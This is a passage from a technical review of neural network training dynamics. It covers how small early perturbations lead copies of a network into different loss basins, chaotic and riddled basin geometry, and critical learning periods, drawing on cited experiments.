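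*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* compares the copies' weights directly. Any layer's table of weights can be split into a ranked series of simple components. The top-ranked ones, which the top singular vectors describe, account for most of the layer's output. Copies that end in one basin tend to agree on these top components. Random perturbations applied long before the components had settled destroyed this agreement, and larger perturbations produced a higher barrier between the final networks. Because the two effects appeared together, the result suggests that copies share a basin when they share their main components. But reordering a layer's neurons also scrambles its singular vectors, so this result, unlike the CKA result, does not rule out relabelling.

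### What makes a network more or less sensitive

Kwok and colleagues repeated the experiment with other training recipes, each of which reached 88% to 90% test accuracy. The table shows sensitivity relative to the standard recipe.

| Recipe | Difference from the standard recipe | Steps | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 25,000 | – |
| Longer warm-up | 20% of training instead of 2% | 25,000 | lower |
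| Larger batches | 512 images instead of 128 | 10,000 | lower, but see below |
| Wider and shallower | 8 layers instead of 20, twice as wide | 25,000 | lowest for a single change |
| Wider and shallower, longer warm-up | both changes | 25,000 | lowest overall |
| Adam | AdamW without weight decay | 20,000 | higher |
| Weight decay | added to SGD | 20,000 | higher, but see below |

**Warm-up.** The benefit of a longer warm-up agrees with the earlier result of Altıntaş and colleagues, who used continuous noise and found that warm-up removed most of the barrier in a small network trained with Adam. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) measured barriers between networks with different initial weights, which may explain why varying the warm-up from 1 to 20 epochs barely changed them. A gentler start can help two copies of a network stay together, but there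 is no obvious reason it would bring together networks that started apart.

**Width and depth.** The wider network was also shallower, which kept the number of weights about the same, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped. Kwok and colleagues suggest that width helped, because very wide networks train almost like linear models. Altıntaş and colleagues found that depth matters too. They used Adam at a high learning rate to train networks with no nonlinear operations. The test barrier was 0.12 percentage points with one layer, 1.3 with two, 48 with four and 68 with eight. A lower learning rate cut the four-layer barrier to 0.07 points but did not help the eight-layer network. With SGD, barriers appeared only in deeper networks that were nonlinear.

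**Optimizer.** Adam had the largest effect of any setting. The highest barriers were around 20, several times those in the standard recipe. A loss that high is far worse than random guessing and means the mixed network is confidently wrong. Copies trained with Adam also finished further apart. Kwok and colleagues speculate that Adam leads networks into sharper regions of the landscape, but they did not test this. Altıntaş and colleagues found the same ranking of optimizers under continuous noise. They also found that gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, can help keep copies connected.

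The evidence on batch size conflicts, even within the butterfly study. The main text and the poster list larger batches among the settings that improve stability, but an appendix reports that they led to higher barriers. Altıntaş and colleagues found no significant effect overall, although increasing the batch size from 1,024 to 30,000 lowered the barrier from 1.3 points to 0.11 in one comparison, which used a two-layer linear network trained with Adam. Hepburn and colleagues found that larger batches helped copies trained on different data, and attributed this to noise averaging out. That explanation can't apply to the butterfly experiment, where both copies receive identical batches, so any effect of batch size there must come from a change in the path that training takes. The large-batch run also took less than half as many steps, which makes the effect of batch size harder to isolate.

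**Weight decay.** The butterfly study also contradicts itself on weight decay. According to the main text and the poster, weight decay makes networks less stable, but according to the appendix it makes them slightly more stable, particularly just after initialization. Altıntaş and colleagues found no significant effect. Weight decay probably has a small effect, but its direction is unsettled.

Kwok and colleagues also cite *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?* (Vlaar and Frankle, 2021) as earlier support for their results on learning rate and batch size. But that paper measured a different quantity, the loss along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its own final weights. For a ResNet-18 trained with little or no weight decay, the loss sometimes rose along that line and sometimes did not. With moderate weight decay the loss fell steadily,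 and with more it stayed flat until close to the end.

Learning rate had no simple effect either. The loss fell steadily at fixed rates of 0.1 and 0.001, but not at 0.01. Vlaar and Frankle concluded that the shape of this line does not reliably predict a network's final accuracy. A network with a smooth path from its own starting point may still be very sensitive to a small weight change, so these results are of little use for predicting whether two copies will separate.

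The most stable recipe, a wide and shallow network with a long warm-up, still produced barriers when perturbed at initialization. Kwok and colleagues tested only this combination and leave open whether another could remove the sensitivity completely. Yet they call instability near initialization universal, a broader claim than the evidence supports. Frankle and colleagues found that LeNet on MNIST was stable to continuous noise from step 0, and Altıntaş and colleagues found the same for a one-hidden-layer network trained with SGD. If a single small perturbation has less effect than continuous noise, such networks should be stable to it too. The butterfly effect at initialization is well established for ResNets on CIFAR-10, but very small networks on easy tasks may not show it.

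### Extensions from 2026

Several 2026 papers apply the method in new settings, but none directly repeats the ResNet-20 experiment. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) studies grokking, in which networks first memorize their training data and only much later do well on new data. The perturbation is a temporary pulse in the regularization, mainly in the weight decay. The later the pulse began, the lower the barrier in test loss between the perturbed network and the undisturbed one. This held on three tasks, with 30, 24 and 16 different initializations, far more than the three runs behind each ResNet-20 result. On the first task, sensitivity varied widely between initializations, and in some runs many perturbed copies never reached 95% test accuracy in the time allowed. A disturbance on that task could therefore affect whether a network learned the task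 in time, as well as which basin it reached.

*Learned, Then Lost* (2026) borrows the barrier and weight-distance measures from the butterfly study but changes the training data instead of the weights.

*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the extension closest to the original design. Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps using AdamW, perturbed copies at ten points during training, and then gave the original and perturbed copies the same batches. AdamW sets each update using running averages of past gradients and of their squares, so a network's weights don't fully determine its next step. Liu and colleagues therefore perturbed the weights in some copies and one of the two averages in others. After 200 steps, they measured how much the updates of the original and perturbed copies differed, relative to the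 size of an update. At a perturbation size of 0.00001, the mean difference was 0.51 when they perturbed the weights, 0.51 for the average gradient and 0.53 for the average square.

Kwok and colleagues perturbed only the weights, so they did not test this second route in their experiments with Adam. Adam's memory could be part of why it makes training more sensitive, although Liu and colleagues did not compare Adam with SGD.

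Liu and colleagues found that sensitivity did not simply decline during training. In their main run, the most sensitive of the ten points was step 2,000, 40% of the way through training, and the least sensitive was step 4,000. With two other seeds, the sensitive point they selected was step 1,500 in one run and step 3,500 in the other. They measured updates, weights and predictions over continuations of at most 2,000 steps, but did not measure barriers between finished networks. Copies that diverge by their measures could still share a basin, so the result does not contradict the ResNet-20 findings.

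## Why are early perturbations amplified and late ones absorbed?

Even a loss with a single weight, such as L(w) = (w² − 1)², can produce both behaviours. This loss has two minima, at w = −1 and w = 1, and a ridge between them at w = 0. The loss is 0 at both minima and 1 on the ridge, so two copies that settle in different minima have a barrier of 1 between them.

Gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 replaces w at each step with

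w − 0.05 · 4w(w² − 1)

Suppose one copy starts at +0.000001 and another at −0.000001. This close to zero, the w² term is negligible, so each step multiplies both weights, and the gap between them, by 1.2. After about 63 steps the copies are at roughly +0.1 and −0.1, and about 20 steps later each is within about 1% of its own minimum. If the copies started a million times closer together, this would take only about 76 more steps.

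Near a minimum, each step multiplies a gap by 0.6 instead. If we nudge one copy by 0.01 there, the gap shrinks to about 0.00006 after ten steps. Only a nudge of about 1, enough to carry the weight past the ridge, would change the outcome.

A small gap can grow without changing the outcome. Two copies that start at w = 0.000001 and w = 0.000002 move almost 0.3 apart, then close up again as both reach w = 1, because they started on the same side of w = 0, the border between the two basins of attraction. Few starting points in this toy loss lie near the border. If we draw w at random between −1 and 1 and add 0.0001, the outcome changes about once in 20,000 tries. But Kwok and colleagues found that changes of this relative size at the start of training reliably produced barriers in ResNet-20, so an explanation has to cover both why small gaps grow and why almost any random start is close to a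 border.

### Curvature and learning rate

The toy loss has a curvature of 12w² − 4, which is −4 on the ridge and 8 at the minima. The growth factors are therefore 1 − 0.05 · (−4) = 1.2 on the ridge and 1 − 0.05 · 8 = 0.6 at the minima.

In a real network the curvature depends on the direction, so it takes a matrix, H, to record it. When two copies receive the same batch, a small gap δ between them changes at each step to approximately

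(I − ηH) δ

where η is the learning rate and I leaves δ unchanged. Along a direction with curvature h, the step multiplies the gap by 1 − ηh. If h is negative, the factor exceeds 1 and the gap grows. If h lies between 0 and 2/η, the gap shrinks. If h is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, so the gap grows and changes sign at every step, because each step overshoots the bottom of the valley by more than it started out. With η = 0.1 this threshold is a curvature of 20. Momentum and Adam change the threshold, but the same reasoning applies.

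Kwok and colleagues use this approximation to derive an upper limit on how far apart two copies can be after t steps. The limit grows exponentially with t, at a rate that depends on the largest growth factor at any step. The gap would reach this limit only if it pointed along the fastest-growing direction at every step, and that direction changes as the weights change.

In 2021 Cohen and colleagues reported that gradient descent on the full dataset typically raises sharpness, the largest curvature, until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, a state they called the edge of stability. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, trained a small transformer and found several curvatures 5% to 14% above 2/η at once, yet training did not diverge. The curvature along the step the optimizer took was equal to 2/η. Curvatures that far above the threshold would multiply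 a gap by 1.1 to 1.28 per step if their directions stayed fixed, but Farid found that the sharpest directions form a cluster whose order changes at every step.

Curvature alone has trouble explaining why late perturbations are absorbed, because if sharpness climbs to the threshold and stays there, networks late in training should amplify small changes too. The toy loss suggests an answer. Its minima have a curvature of 8, so they start to repel nearby weights when the step size exceeds 2/8, or 0.25. At a step size of 0.3, the weight never settles but jumps between about 0.73 and 1.14. Both values are on the same side of the ridge, so overshooting doesn't move the weight to the other minimum. Something similar may happen in real networks, since copies that share a basin can still finish far apart.

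### Chaotic training

At still larger step sizes, the toy loss becomes chaotic. In *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025) raised the step size on a rescaled version of this loss. The weight cycled through two values, then four, then eight, and eventually moved with no repeating pattern. Once the pattern stops repeating, two copies of the weight that start at nearly the same value separate exponentially.

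The usual measure of such separation is the Lyapunov exponent:

λ = (1/t) · ln( d(t) / d(0) )

Here d(0) is a very small initial distance between two copies and d(t) is their distance after t steps. A positive exponent means the distance grows exponentially. For the toy loss with a step size of 0.05, the exponent is 0.18 near the ridge and −0.51 near a minimum. In theory the exponent is a long-run average, but training runs end and their learning rates change, so researchers compute it over a limited number of steps and call it a finite-time exponent.

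Jiménez-González and colleagues measured these exponents in a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons and about 50,000 weights, trained on MNIST. They used the full dataset at every step and a fixed learning rate, so training had no randomness. For each of 50 initializations, they made five copies and moved every weight in each copy by a random amount of up to 0.00000001.

With a learning rate of 10, the distance grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then levelled off. The average exponent was 0.68, so the distance nearly doubled at each step. There was no exponential growth at low learning rates. It appeared for some initializations as the rate rose from 1 towards 10, and for nearly all of them at 7.5. At 7.5 the network also needed the fewest steps to reach 90% test accuracy, and sharpness later approached 2/η. At a rate of 20 the network learned nothing useful. Deeper networks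 and a convolutional network behaved similarly, as did networks trained on other datasets, including CIFAR-10.

Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026), in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, summarized each state of the same MNIST network with a single number and recovered the same exponents from these numbers. They also extracted the time when exponential separation ends. After that time, the spacings between the copies' final states followed the same distribution for every initialization, apart from overall scale.

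Exponential growth followed by levelling off would explain why the size of an early perturbation matters so little. If the gap between the perturbed and unperturbed runs doubles at each step, making the perturbation a thousand times smaller delays the levelling off by only about ten steps, and thousands of steps remain when the perturbation comes at the start of training.

These measurements don't explain why late perturbations have less effect. Jiménez-González and colleagues perturbed their networks only at initialization. The distance may have levelled off because the copies were already as far apart as they could get, and a new perturbation at that point might have grown just as fast. They also used learning rates that they describe as unconventionally large, and the chaos disappeared at ordinary rates. This does not rule out chaos in the ResNet-20 of Kwok and colleagues, which trained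 at a peak rate of 0.1 with small batches and momentum, because rates are hard to compare across designs. The chaos experiments also didn't measure barriers, and chaos does not imply a barrier. In the toy loss, for example, step sizes between about 0.33 and 0.40 mostly give chaotic motion, but a weight that starts between 0 and 1 never crosses to the negative side.

### Growth that is not exponential

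Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth by tracking weight distance and the loss barrier throughout the training of ResNet-20. Neither grew exponentially. They concluded that the linear approximation does not describe the divergence and that some other mechanism must determine its rate.

A second result from the same measurements also conflicts with the linear approximation. The curves for different perturbation sizes were so nearly identical that Kwok and colleagues averaged them together. If each step simply multiplied the gap between the copies, a perturbation a thousand times larger would have kept them a thousand times further apart. The approximation must therefore have failed well before the end of training.

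Exponential growth could still occur for a short time. A burst like the one in the MNIST network, which lasted about 30 steps, would take up roughly 0.1% of a 25,000-step run and be easy to miss on a plot of the whole run. The slower growth that follows would then reflect two copies that are already in different parts of the loss landscape, too far apart for the local curvature to predict how the distance between them changes. Measuring that distance at every one of the first few hundred steps would show whether such a burst occurs.

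Distance and barrier were closely related at the end of training, and in the vision experiments that started from random weights, the barrier rose with the logarithm of the distance. Kwok and colleagues mention an exception from a 2023 study by Sarnthein and colleagues, in which a student network learned to imitate a teacher network with random weights. A student that started very close to the teacher moved far from it during training, yet no barrier appeared between the two. Kwok and colleagues could not explain why that student stayed in the teacher's basin when their own copies did not stay together. Amplifying a small initial gap is evidently not enough to create a barrier in real networks either.

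### Fractal borders

We also need to explain why a random starting point would lie so close to a border. A border with detail at every scale can come close to far more starting points than a smooth one, and repeatedly applying even a simple rule can produce such a border.

Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, found a fractal boundary in neural network training. He trained a network with one hidden layer and 272 weights on 272 random examples, using separate learning rates for the input and output layers. He ran 500 training steps at each point on a grid of the two rates, with the same initial weights and data each time, and coloured the point by whether training converged or diverged. He then zoomed in on the border about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time. New detail kept appearing over more than ten powers of ten, until he reached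 the limits of computer arithmetic.

The fractal dimension is one measure of this detail. It is 1 for a smooth line and approaches 2 for a line so convoluted that it nearly fills the plane. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) gives the range in Sohl-Dickstein's experiments as 1.17 to 1.98. Sohl-Dickstein also found fractal borders with small batches, with a single training example, in a network with no nonlinear operations, and when varying the average of the initial weights together with the learning rate. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* reports fractal-like borders in transformers.

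Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, tested what kind of loss produces a fractal border by adding a ripple to a simple loss and making it progressively rougher. The border became fractal at the roughness where the loss stopped being convex, so very little complexity is needed. This agrees with Sohl-Dickstein's observation that not every part of the border is fractal. If only the output layer learns, training reduces to linear regression, which is convex and has a smooth border.

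These experiments test whether training succeeds, mostly as learning rates vary, whereas the butterfly effect concerns starting weights, and both copies train successfully. Also, an ordinary fractal border has no area, so most points are some distance from it, and a small enough change doesn't alter their outcome.

The uncertainty exponent measures how small is small enough. Let f(ε) be the probability that a random change of size ε to the starting point alters the outcome. For small ε, it usually follows a power law:

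f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

*The Basins Zoo* (Wagemakers, 2025), a catalogue of systems with several possible outcomes, explains that the exponent φ equals the dimension of the space of starting points minus the dimension of the border. In the toy loss, the space is a line and the border is a point, so φ = 1 − 0 = 1. The catalogue also describes a two-dimensional system with a border of dimension 1.8, which gives φ = 0.2. Halving f requires shrinking ε by a factor of 2^(1/φ).

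| Exponent φ | Example | Reduction in ε needed to halve f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the toy loss | 2-fold |
| 0.2 | a border of dimension 1.8 in a plane | 32-fold |
| 0.08 | the four-weight network described below | about 5,800-fold |
| 0 | no dependence on ε | no reduction is enough |

### Riddled basins of attraction

Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, revised in 2026, propose that training can have even more extreme borders. A basin of attraction is riddled if it has holes everywhere, so that however closely we zoom in on any of its points, a nonzero share of the neighbourhood leads to a different outcome. Two riddled basins are intermingled if they fill each other's holes. Unlike an ordinary fractal border, this structure takes up volume, so mathematicians call it a fat fractal. *Periodic-orbit analysis and scaling laws of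 intermingled basins of attraction* (2009), which studies an ecological model, notes that when basins are intermingled, even knowing the starting point far more precisely does little to reduce uncertainty about the outcome.

The toy loss appears in a classic example from physics. Wagemakers describes a particle that moves with friction through the landscape (1 − x²)² + (x + 1.9)y² while a periodic force pushes it back and forth along x. A particle that starts out moving along the line y = 0 stays on it, because the landscape is symmetric about the line, and moves chaotically in the double well. Particles that start off the line either fall onto it or escape to infinity, and the starting points that lead to each outcome are mixed together at every scale the simulation could resolve.

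Ly and Gong argue that the ingredients of this example also occur in neural networks. They demonstrate this with a network small enough to analyse, which has one input, two hidden neurons and four weights. It learns eight random examples by gradient descent on all of them at once, with a learning rate of 2.7. The argument goes as follows:

1. **Symmetry.** Swapping the two hidden neurons leaves the network's output unchanged.
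2. **An invariant subspace.** If the two neurons have identical weights, they receive identical updates and remain identical. The weight settings with identical neurons form a plane that training cannot leave once it is exactly on it. The activation function is symmetric too, so there is a second such plane on which the neurons are exact opposites.
3. **A chaotic attractor.** At this learning rate, training on the first plane never settles. Its largest Lyapunov exponent along the plane is 0.119.
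4. **Weak attraction.** Networks near the plane drift towards it on average, with an exponent of −0.019, or about 2% per step. But the average hides stretches in which they move away. Over 32 steps the finite-time exponent was positive 28.9% of the time, over 128 steps 9.8%, and over 512 steps 0.7%.
5. **Competing outcomes.** A network that moves away can end up on the second plane, or its weights can grow without limit.

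The holes come from combining the last three steps. Certain points on the plane repel nearby networks, and each has a wedge of starting weights beside it that lead elsewhere. Chaotic motion carries networks close to every part of the attractor, so other starting weights lead into these wedges after one or more training steps. All these starting weights form holes throughout the basin of attraction.

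Ly and Gong mapped the outcome for a grid of 2,047 by 2,047 starting points and saw the two outcomes interleaved at each magnification. They estimated φ at 0.080 from 10,000 pairs of starting points at each of many distances. They derived the invariant planes exactly but relied on simulation for the chaotic attractor and the repelling points, although their abstract describes the route to riddling as established analytically. They inferred the existence of the repelling points from the fluctuations in step 4.

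The learning rate determines whether riddling occurs. At a rate of 0.1 the map showed none, at 1 it had both solid and riddled regions, and at 2.7 the full effect appeared. At 3 the chaotic motion became temporary.

### Results in deeper networks

Ly and Gong then looked for the same signs in larger networks, training about 500,000 in total. Their main example was a VGG-12, a 12-layer image classifier, cut down to 12,036 weights. They trained it on MNIST digits after deliberately mislabelling half of the training images. The wrong labels made the task harder and made neurons vanish sooner, which shortened the experiments. The networks still reached an average test accuracy of 97.6%. Every run used the same batches in the same order, and the tests on a CPU were fully deterministic.

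In these networks, several neurons in the last hidden layer shrank to nearly nothing during the 30 epochs of training. Ly and Gong defined each run's outcome as the set of neurons that shrank this way. A grid of 255 by 255 starting points produced 1,772 different outcomes.

Near one reference network, shrinking ε by ten powers of ten did not change the probability of a different outcome, which gives φ = 0.000 ± 0.002. The smallest change that the computer could represent was a flip of the last bit of a single weight. Among pairs of runs that differed only by such flips, 47.7% had different outcomes.

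Churn also stayed at about 2.9% regardless of the size of the change, against a possible maximum of 4.8% at that accuracy. In a version trained with correct labels, φ was −0.003 ± 0.007 and churn averaged 3.5% over six powers of ten, so the mislabelling is not the cause. At the smallest changes in that version, churn fell to zero, which Ly and Gong attribute to the limits of computer arithmetic.

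Lowering the learning rate restored reproducibility. With correct labels, reducing it from 0.1 to 0.001 cut churn to about 0.4%. In most of the configurations tested, the learning rates that gave reproducible outcomes also gave worse training performance. The paper describes this as a trade-off, but it did not occur with correct labels.

### Testing the riddling proposal

Riddling predicts a flat f(ε), but a flat f(ε) doesn't prove riddling. *Riddled-like Basin in Two-Dimensional Map for Bouncing Motion of an Inelastic Particle* describes a system, a ball on a vibrating board, with an uncertainty exponent of 0.0006. The system's basin of attraction does not meet the mathematical definition of riddling, but almost no direct measurement of its shape can distinguish it from a riddled basin.

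Strong amplification over a limited time can have the same effect. Motter, Gruiz and colleagues (2013), in *Doubly Transient Chaos*, simulated a pendulum that swings over three magnets and loses energy to friction until it stops above one of them. Nearby swings separate exponentially for a while, and a map of the outcomes looks fractal, but at extremely small scales the uncertainty exponent climbs towards 1, the value for a simple border. Chen, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Slim Fractals*, simulated a ball rolling on a smooth roulette wheel with three slots. The borders for two wheel shapes both looked fractal at ordinary resolution, but one became simple at scales of around 10⁻¹⁵, while new detail still appeared in the other near 10⁻³¹.

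Modest amplification would be enough to mimic riddling in the VGG-12. Thirty epochs with 128 images per batch take about 14,000 steps. Over those steps, a gap would grow by a factor of 10¹⁰ if training multiplied it by only 1.0016 per step on average, or by 1.26 per step if all the growth took place in the first hundred. If training also mixed the outcomes thoroughly at large scales, f(ε) would look flat down to the smallest change the computer can represent. Repeating the experiment in higher-precision arithmetic would show whether f eventually falls.

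Training is most like the pendulum when it uses full batches and a low learning rate, because the loss then only falls, as the pendulum's energy does. Training on a fixed cycle of small batches is more like pushing the pendulum periodically. Ly and Gong report that the riddling-like behaviour persists in full-batch training, so the small batches alone do not produce it. They present riddling in deep networks as a candidate explanation that fits the data, but they did not show that the VGG-12 has a chaotic attractor inside an invariant subspace, which they consider too computationally demanding to establish for large networks.

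Separately, a change in which neurons vanish may not mean that the network has reached a different basin. If the third neuron vanishes in one run and the seventh in another, the networks may differ only in how their neurons are numbered. Ly and Gong measured churn for this reason, and the 2.9% they found shows that the functions do differ somewhat. But they didn't measure barriers, so we don't know whether two VGG-12s with different vanished neurons are in separate basins. The basins may differ in fewer than the 47.7% of pairs whose vanished neurons differ.

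The 47.7% figure was also measured around one reference network, chosen in a region where the outcomes were visibly mixed. Ly and Gong say that their results hold for other reference points, but 47.7% is not an average over random initializations.

### How the accounts fit the observations

Curvature, chaos and riddling are compatible ideas. Curvature determines whether a small gap grows at a given step. Chaos is growth that persists over many steps, and riddling is one way the outcomes can be arranged when chaos occurs near an invariant subspace. The table applies each idea to the results on image classifiers.

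| Observation | Curvature | Temporary chaos | Riddling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tiny change at the start is enough | only if a border is close | yes, if growth mixes the outcomes | yes |
| The size of an early change hardly matters | once the gap has stopped being small | yes | yes |
| Small late changes leave the basin the same | yes, where curvature is between 0 and 2/η | yes, if the chaos has ended | only if the holes have become rare |
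| Longer warm-up reduces sensitivity | for overshooting, not for ridges | yes | yes |
| Distance does not grow exponentially over the whole run | only if the gap soon stops being small | only if the growth is brief | no clear prediction |

The effect of warm-up helps to distinguish growth on ridges from growth by overshooting. On a ridge, where curvature is negative, a lower learning rate only slows the growth. With a step size of 0.005 instead of 0.05, the two copies in the toy loss take about 580 steps to reach ±0.1 instead of 63, but they still fall to opposite minima. A lower rate can prevent growth by overshooting altogether, because that growth requires curvature above 2/η, which rises as η falls. Longer warm-up makes ResNet-20 less sensitive, which suggests that overshooting contributes to the butterfly effect. Ridges could account for the sensitivity that remained.

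Curvature may also explain why the direction of a perturbation matters late in training but not at the start. A random perturbation to a million weights has only about a thousandth of its length along any given direction. Early on, gaps could grow fast enough to make up for this. Later, if gaps grow along only a few steep directions, a batch perturbation would have more effect than a random one of the same size, because gradients tend to point along steep directions. Kwok and colleagues did not test this explanation. The slowing of the tangent kernel also fits an explanation based on curvature, since a network that behaves more like a linear model has less negative curvature.

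Late perturbations are the hardest for riddling to explain. If the holes extend to the attractor, even an arbitrarily small change always has some chance of altering the outcome. Ly and Gong see this as a strength, because other researchers have found that sensitivity falls during training without disappearing. They link the decline to critical learning periods. In the butterfly experiments, however, small changes halfway through training produced no barrier. This result limits how common the holes can be but does not rule them out, since if they made up 1% of the neighbourhood, the three runs per setting would all miss them 97% of the time.

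Under the riddling proposal, two networks with different symmetries should differ in reproducibility even if they reach the same edge of stability, because the symmetries create the subspaces in which the competing attractors lie. Curvature alone does not predict this difference. Ly and Gong cite evidence that removing symmetries from a network makes its final state depend less on its initial weights. Nobody has yet mapped the basins of attraction of a network with its symmetries removed, which has no matched or vanished neurons to distinguish the outcomes.

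## Are critical learning periods the same phenomenon?

A temporary defect in the training data can also have an effect that lasts to the end of a run. It leaves the network less accurate, whereas a small weight change usually leaves accuracy about the same. Researchers call the early stretch in which this damage occurs a critical learning period, a term from biology. For example, a kitten that has one eye covered early in its development permanently loses sight in that eye. Sensitivity to data defects and the butterfly effect both fade as training goes on, but the evidence suggests that they are different phenomena with some causes in common.

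### Training on blurred images

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017, formally published in 2019), Achille, Rovere and Soatto imitated a cataract by shrinking each CIFAR-10 image from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again, which removed the fine detail. They trained convolutional networks on the blurred images for N epochs and then on clear ones for another 160, and plotted final test accuracy against N. Every network therefore trained on the same number of clear images, regardless of N.

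If the blur continued beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one trained only on clear images, and its final error was up to three times as high. In a second experiment, the blur lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while accuracy would normally still be rising quickly, and had little or no effect when it began much later.

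The damage was visible in the first layer, whose filters respond to small patterns in the image. Networks trained on clear images developed filters for fine detail, but networks that saw blurred images for too long had only smooth filters, and later training on clear images did not produce the missing ones.

Networks that first trained on upside-down images, or with the ten labels swapped around, soon recovered with no lasting harm. Upside-down photographs contain the same fine detail as upright ones, and swapped labels can be corrected in the last layer. Replacing every image with random noise did some harm, but less than blurring. Achille and colleagues suggest that noise gives the network no information about real images, while blurred images train it to ignore fine detail.

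*Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* found critical periods in a ResNet-18, in a fully connected network trained on MNIST, and when training with Adam. The effect was stronger in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) extended the method to networks with two input pathways by blurring the images in only one.

The learning rate in the main experiment fell by 3% every epoch, to 16% of its starting value after 60 epochs and 1.4% after 140. This complicates the result, because networks that saw blurred images for longer also started on the clear ones with a lower learning rate. Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fixed rate and still found a critical period, although it lasted longer. But the fixed rate was 0.001, one-fiftieth of the usual starting rate, so these networks never trained on clear images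 at a high rate either.

### Fisher information

To look for a cause, Achille and colleagues measured Fisher information, which captures how strongly a network's predictions depend on its weights. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the network gives to label y for image x. The Fisher information matrix is

F = E[ ∇ log p(y|x) · ∇ log p(y|x)ᵀ ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The average, E, covers all the images and, for each image, labels drawn from the network's own predictions rather than the correct labels. If we change the weights by a small amount δ, the predictions change by an amount roughly proportional to δᵀFδ. The full matrix is too large to compute for a real network, so the researchers used its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace equals the average squared length of the gradient.

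Consider a model with a single weight w that gives one of two labels probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Its Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at w = 0, where the model is guessing, and 0.018 at w = 4, where p is 0.98.

In a ResNet trained on clear images, the trace rose sharply at first, then fell once accuracy began to level off. The network's sensitivity to blur followed a similar curve. Achille and colleagues also measured the information in each layer. After training on clear images, most of it was in the middle layers of their convolutional network. After 100 epochs of blur, more of it was in the top layers, and it stayed there when the images became clear. If the blur ended earlier, the information partly moved back. Upside-down images did not change the distribution.

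They interpret their results to mean that a network forms its strong connections early and then loses the ability to rearrange them. The layer results support this, but the overall rise and fall in Fisher information is weaker evidence because, as in the one-weight model, Fisher information falls when predictions become confident, whether or not the network could still change.

### Critical periods in linear networks

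In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) looked for the simplest network with a critical period. They chose deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear operations.

Their first model has two pathways that receive the same input, like two eyes, and adds their outputs together. The task breaks down into separate features, each with a target strength s. Let a and b be the strengths with which pathways A and B represent a feature. If each pathway has D layers that contribute equally, a grows at a rate proportional to

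a^(2 − 2/D) · (s − a − b)

and b grows in the same way, with b in place of the first a. The bracket is the remaining error, which both pathways share, so growth stops when a and b add up to s. With one layer, the first factor is always 1 and the pathways grow equally fast. With more layers, the pathway that is ahead grows faster.

Suppose s is 10, and B is blocked until A has reached 1, while B remains at 0.01. The equation gives these final strengths once B is unblocked:

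| Layers per pathway | Pathway A | Pathway B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 9.90 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 9.99 | 0.01 |

With several layers, A learns almost the whole feature before B can catch up. If the block comes after a and b already add up to 10, no error remains, so nothing changes. Depth and competition are therefore enough to make the effect of an early block permanent and a late block harmless.

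Kleinman and colleagues confirmed this by training networks with four layers per pathway and blocking B for 150 epochs. When the block began at the start of training, A learned every feature. When it began at epoch 400, it affected only the four weakest features, which the network had not yet learned. When it began at epoch 750, it had no effect. The learning rate was constant throughout, so this kind of critical period does not require a falling learning rate.

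However, the two-pathway network always ends up computing the same function, so the block does not reduce its accuracy. To study accuracy, Kleinman and colleagues used a second task, in which a network fills in the missing entries of a 100 by 100 table from 2,000 known ones. The task's difficulty depends on the table's rank, which is the number of independent patterns that make it up. Deep linear networks that start from small weights tend to find a low-rank solution, because strong patterns grow faster than weak ones.

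The networks trained first on a table of rank 10 and then on one of rank 5. The longer the first stage lasted, the worse the networks with two or three layers filled in the second table. By then they had learned too many patterns to return to a simple solution. A one-layer network was unaffected, but its error was already high even when trained from scratch, at 0.795 compared with 0.0001 for three layers.

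Starting with a rank-2 table did no harm, and neither did starting with the rank-10 table when at least 3,000 entries were known. A bad start matters here only if the later data allow several solutions. This may help explain why a network trained for a long time on blurred images can then fit all its clear training images and still do badly on new ones.

### Weight decay and the early learning rate

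Training settings can also have their main effect early. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) switched weight decay on or off at different points in 200-epoch runs. Weight decay is a form of regularization, a constraint meant to help a network do well on new data. Researchers had usually assumed it works by changing which solutions are best at the end of training.

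Weight decay had more effect early in training than near the end. Switching it off after about epoch 100 did not measurably hurt performance. Switching it on at epoch 50 rather than at the start raised ResNet-18's test error on CIFAR-10 from 5% to 7%, even though it then stayed on for the rest of the run. When Golatkar and colleagues applied weight decay for only 50 epochs, accuracy improved by 1.92 percentage points if it began at epoch 0, 1.39 points at epoch 25 and 0.24 points at epoch 50.

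The timing of data augmentation mattered less. Applying it for 50 epochs helped about equally at most points in training, though continuing it beyond about epoch 100 brought no further gain. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) uses this kind of result to save computation. It tracks how far each layer's weights have rotated from their initial direction to estimate when the critical period ends, then stops compute-heavy steps such as augmentation. This cut training costs by a factor of up to 2.5, with little loss of accuracy.

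The weight-decay experiments also suggest that high Fisher information is not a reliable sign of damage. Networks damaged by blur had more of it than healthy ones, but in the weight-decay experiments, networks whose Fisher information peaked higher tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.92. Fisher information at the end of training had no significant correlation with accuracy.

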